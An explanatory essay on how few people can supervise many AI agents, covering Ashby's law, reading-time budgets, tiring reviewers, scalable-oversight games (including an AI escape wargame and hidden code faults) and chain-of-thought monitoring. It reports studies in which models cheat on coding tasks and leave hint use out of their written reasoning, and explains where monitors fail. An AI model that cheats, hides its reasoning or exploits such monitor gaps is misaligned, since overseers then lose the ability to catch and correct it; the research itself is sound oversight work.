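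Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Thomas Sheridan of MIT studied supervisory control, in which a computer does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the easy parts of a job leaves operators with the hard parts and takes away the practice that maintained their skills. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer applied Ashby's law to management and called the result variety engineering. He advised managers to amplify their own variety, for example by delegating, and attenuate the variety that reaches them, for example by reading summaries. Beer also devised an alarm that goes straight to the accountable person, bypassing the hierarchy. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron revive it for supervising agents in *The CASE Framework* (2026).

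### What a supervisor can do and what he does

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people want to achieve. Someone is in control if they can set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and reliably achieve them. People therefore don't control the sunrise, which happens without any action, or a lottery they play fairly, which they can't reliably win. Control requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; requisite variety; and subordinates whose goals are compatible enough with one's own. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court flooded with fake evidence made with AI may stop reaching reliable verdicts.

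For supervision, the most useful part of the paper is its distinction between intrinsic variety, which is what a system could do, and effective variety, which is what it will actually do in operation. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if someone has set it never to run at full power, the house will still get cold. Chin and colleagues hold that effective variety is what counts under Ashby's law.

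A reviewer who can approve or reject each of an agent's requests has an intrinsic variety of 1 bit per request. His effective variety is zero if he approves everything and about 0.08 bits if he rejects one request in 100. Effective variety can still overstate his control. A reviewer who decides by coin toss has an effective variety of 1 bit, but random verdicts contribute nothing to control in the entropy form of Ashby's law.

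Variety also depends on timing. A thermostat that takes one reading a year cannot keep a room warm, however powerful the boiler. Similarly, a supervisor who checks every hour cannot stop a mistake that an agent makes and completes within a second. By the data-rate theorem, if errors grow between checks, a supervisor who gets too little information will eventually lose control. Volume can also overwhelm people. An office that easily answers one request for information may miss its legal deadline when a thousand arrive together.

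AI can change supervisors' skills as well as their workload. Chin and colleagues cite evidence that endoscopists who used AI continuously became worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Bainbridge described the same loss of skill through lack of practice.

The paper gives no way to measure any of these quantities, and its version of the law is stricter than Ashby's. It requires a system's effective variety to match that of its environment, whereas Ashby's regulator can ignore differences that do not affect the outcome and can accept a range of outcomes. That leeway is the main reason to think a few people might supervise many agents.

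### Who has measured the variety

Telukunta and colleagues noticed that earlier applications of Ashby's law to AI were only qualitative, and proposed that organisations certify their oversight with an inequality. Their first version is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O),

where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the state of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never be greater than H(O). Every oversight system therefore satisfies the inequality. The coin-tossing reviewer passes easily, because his verdicts share no information with the agents' behaviour and the right-hand side is zero.

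The second version can at least fail:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

G is the gain from tools such as automatic sorting and summaries. Telukunta and colleagues want any shortfall to block deployment. Their three studies classify 62 reported failures, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments, but measure none of the three terms. Weak supervision played some part in 69 per cent of the failures, which is a reason to care about supervision but does not show how much variety a supervisor needs.

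They also argue that unaided human oversight is mathematically certain to fail, because the variety of agents grows combinatorially while that of people stays fixed. The number of combinations does grow that way, and ten independent agents with four possible behaviours each have about a million joint behaviours. But that is only 20 bits, compared with 2 for a single agent, and most of the combinations may be equally acceptable.

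Two other papers make more limited use of the law. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an occasional audit is the wrong kind of regulator for agents that keep choosing new courses of action, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the law to the agent's design in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*. They require its internal states and its possible responses each to have at least as much variety as its task, which does not determine how many people should watch it.

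*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much information a language model's scores carry when it acts as a judge. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the judge's scores carried 1.56. When the researchers let the judge report in other ways, such as free text, the methods' ranking followed the accuracy of the reports rather than their capacity in bits. The paper's score for the feedback loop also varied with what the judge saw. It was −0.120 when the judge saw none of an instruction's constraints, 0.042 when it saw 63 per cent of them and 0.048 when it saw them all. None of the papers in this group makes a comparable measurement of human supervisors.

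### A reading budget

A simpler calculation leaves out variety and counts reading time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the condition as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is now the number of outputs that need review in some period, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 1,000 words a minute, and a reviewer reads 250. The agents produce a million words a minute, so reading everything takes 4,000 reviewers at any moment. Covering every hour of the week with people who work 40 hours would take 16,800. That allows no time for thinking, checking or breaks.

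Organisations can reduce the number in several ways. The figures below are illustrative, with each agent's output in one minute treated as a report.

| Method | Words to read per minute | Reviewers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | wages |
| Read a random 1 per cent | 10,000 | 40 | misses 99% of one-off harms |
| Read what an alarm flags | about 20,900 | 84 | misses what the alarm misses |
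| Restrict agents, read the risky 5 per cent | 50,000 | 200 | agents can do less |
| Read AI summaries a twentieth as long | 50,000 | 200 | misses what the summaries omit |

Sampling works well for catching repeated mistakes but is nearly useless against a single disastrous action. If an agent makes the same mistake in 300 reports, a random 1 per cent sample will include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time, but it has only a 1 per cent chance of including a mistake that occurs once.

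The alarm in the table flags 90 per cent of harmful reports and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If one report in 1,000 is harmful, it flags about 21 reports a minute, of which roughly one in 23 is a real problem, and it misses one harmful report every ten minutes. If harmful reports are a hundred times rarer, checking the false alarms still takes 80 reviewers, but only about one alert in 2,200 is a real problem, which makes it hard for them to stay attentive.

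Limiting what agents may do reduces the variety of the disturbances themselves. If an agent cannot send money, nobody needs to check its payments. The remaining risky actions have to wait for a person's approval, because emergency switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns. The same paper notes that oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of having an autonomous agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests a partial remedy in which software identifies which planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the agent continue with the others.

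AI-assisted review saves the most reading, especially when systems are combined. If the alarm picks the reports and a second system shortens each to 50 words, five people can keep up. But the data-processing inequality implies that someone who reads only the summary cannot learn more about the report than the summary preserves. If summaries leave out the evidence in a fifth of harmful cases, independently of which cases the alarm misses, the reviewers can catch at most 72 per cent of harmful reports, and at least about 17 an hour would get past them. A further AI reviewer helps only if it distinguishes cases that the existing ones confuse.

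Reading every word of a log is sometimes not enough either. In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another, with permission, sends a message to a trading desk. A log that lists both actions doesn't show whether information passed from the first agent to the second, and adding more readers would not help. The record has to show where the message's content came from and which documents were confidential. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether expert panels do better with such records, but has not reported results.

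### Reviewers who tire

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after many reviews, whereas the budget treats the hundredth decision as equal to the first. An automatic guard scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and passed the riskier ones to the reviewer. At first the reviewer caught every dangerous action. After a set number of reviews, each further one reduced the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent.

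| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a tireless reviewer, the best policy was to send almost every action for review, because Turan counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm. When the reviewer could tire, sending fewer actions for review let fewer dangerous ones through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The model also assumes that the reviewer never recovers. The percentages mean little outside this small, deliberately difficult set of actions.

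It was also somewhat unclear which actions the reviewer should have caught. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The three roles' labels had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

Evidence about real people supports this, though little of it concerns agents. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less often valid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone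 wrong. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so it is uncertain whether these results apply in a working office.

Developers could measure how much human oversight their agents need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticizes them for judging agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput and treating oversight as a separate matter. Agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. In one evaluation described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work, about a third more than the 29.6 per cent the other needed.

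### Ten bits a second

Some writers look for a more basic limit in the human brain. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. The senses, by contrast, take in something like a billion bits a second.

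Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the rapid, mostly unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance. The objection matters less for a supervisor at a desk, whose job consists of deliberate choices.

Even so, what limits him is probably the work of finding out which actions are harmful, rather than the rate of 10 bits a second. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the correct verdict on an action contains only about 0.011 bits on average, because it is nearly always "harmless". A million verdicts contain about 11,400 bits, which a person could express in 19 minutes. At 1,000 actions a minute, the agents would need almost 17 hours to take a million actions. But finding out whether an action is harmful may take hours of reading for a single bit. As with the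 program that scrambles passwords, an agent's record can contain the answer even when extracting it takes a lot of work.

### Supervisors weaker than the agent

Extra reviewers don't help if none of them would recognise the harm. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods for having a weaker supervisor oversee a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between the two. They used language models as both the "Guard", which tries to keep control, and the "Houdini", which tries to defeat the Guard.

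They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win one game in 11. Each model had a general rating, from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each of four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

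More capable models made better Guards in all four games, but the size of the improvement varied. In Debate and Wargames, general ability made little difference to the Houdinis, so the Guards improved relative to them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved faster than the Guards. The stronger models were better at writing faulty programs that worked as planned but no better at getting a working one past the Guard, which makes the result less alarming.

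Engels and colleagues then considered a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general rating adds one point to both roles. The Guard then has an even chance against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps has a 76 per cent chance of success, so the chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, it succeeds 52 per cent of the time. If the Guard has no advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, a single step across the same gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and splitting it into smaller steps lowers the chance further.

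Using the ratings from their experiments, they estimated the best chance of success across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. These figures are calculated from fitted lines, and nobody has run such a chain. The players were also acting out roles, and a third model decided what happened in the wargame. The spread of the figures is more informative than any one of them, since it suggests that task design can matter more to a supervisor than being somewhat more capable.

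### Written reasoning as a channel

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A supervisor can observe this reasoning as well as the answer or action. For example, one agent may delete a file because the task required it, while another deletes the same file to hide a mistake. The actions look identical, but the supervisor may be able to tell them apart by reading each agent's chain of thought.

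In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that developers should protect the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Their main reason for trusting this reasoning is that a model's architecture limits how much it can compute for each token, so on a sufficiently long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The argument does not cover easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything. They called the opportunity fragile because different training methods, or designs that reason without words, could remove it. They asked developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

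Measurements so far show that reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor catch cheating, but that the reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. At OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor caught 95 per cent of one kind of cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned doing so only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The two results are compatible because a model can use a simple hint without reasoning about it in writing, whereas cheating on a long coding task takes planning.

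A chain of thought that shows no misbehavior is therefore weaker evidence than one that does. Its value as evidence can also change between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A developer who calibrated a monitor on an earlier model has to measure the monitor's error rate again on the new model before relying on it. The reasoning also adds to the amount people have to read, so in practice another model usually reads it first.

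### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no ratio of reviewers to systems and no minimum time per decision. It covers only some agents, depending on what people use them for.

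The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Telukunta and colleagues still gave the original date in a paper dated 12 August 2026, after the postponement.

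The delay gives companies time to work out what effective oversight requires. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that when an agent can do irreversible things with unacceptable risks, someone must be able to intervene while it is working, because reviewing its actions afterwards is not enough. It also reports a legal scholar's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures he had no realistic chance of preventing. A company that assigned one reviewer to the 1,000 agents above would put him in that position, since he could read only 0.025 per cent of what they wrote.
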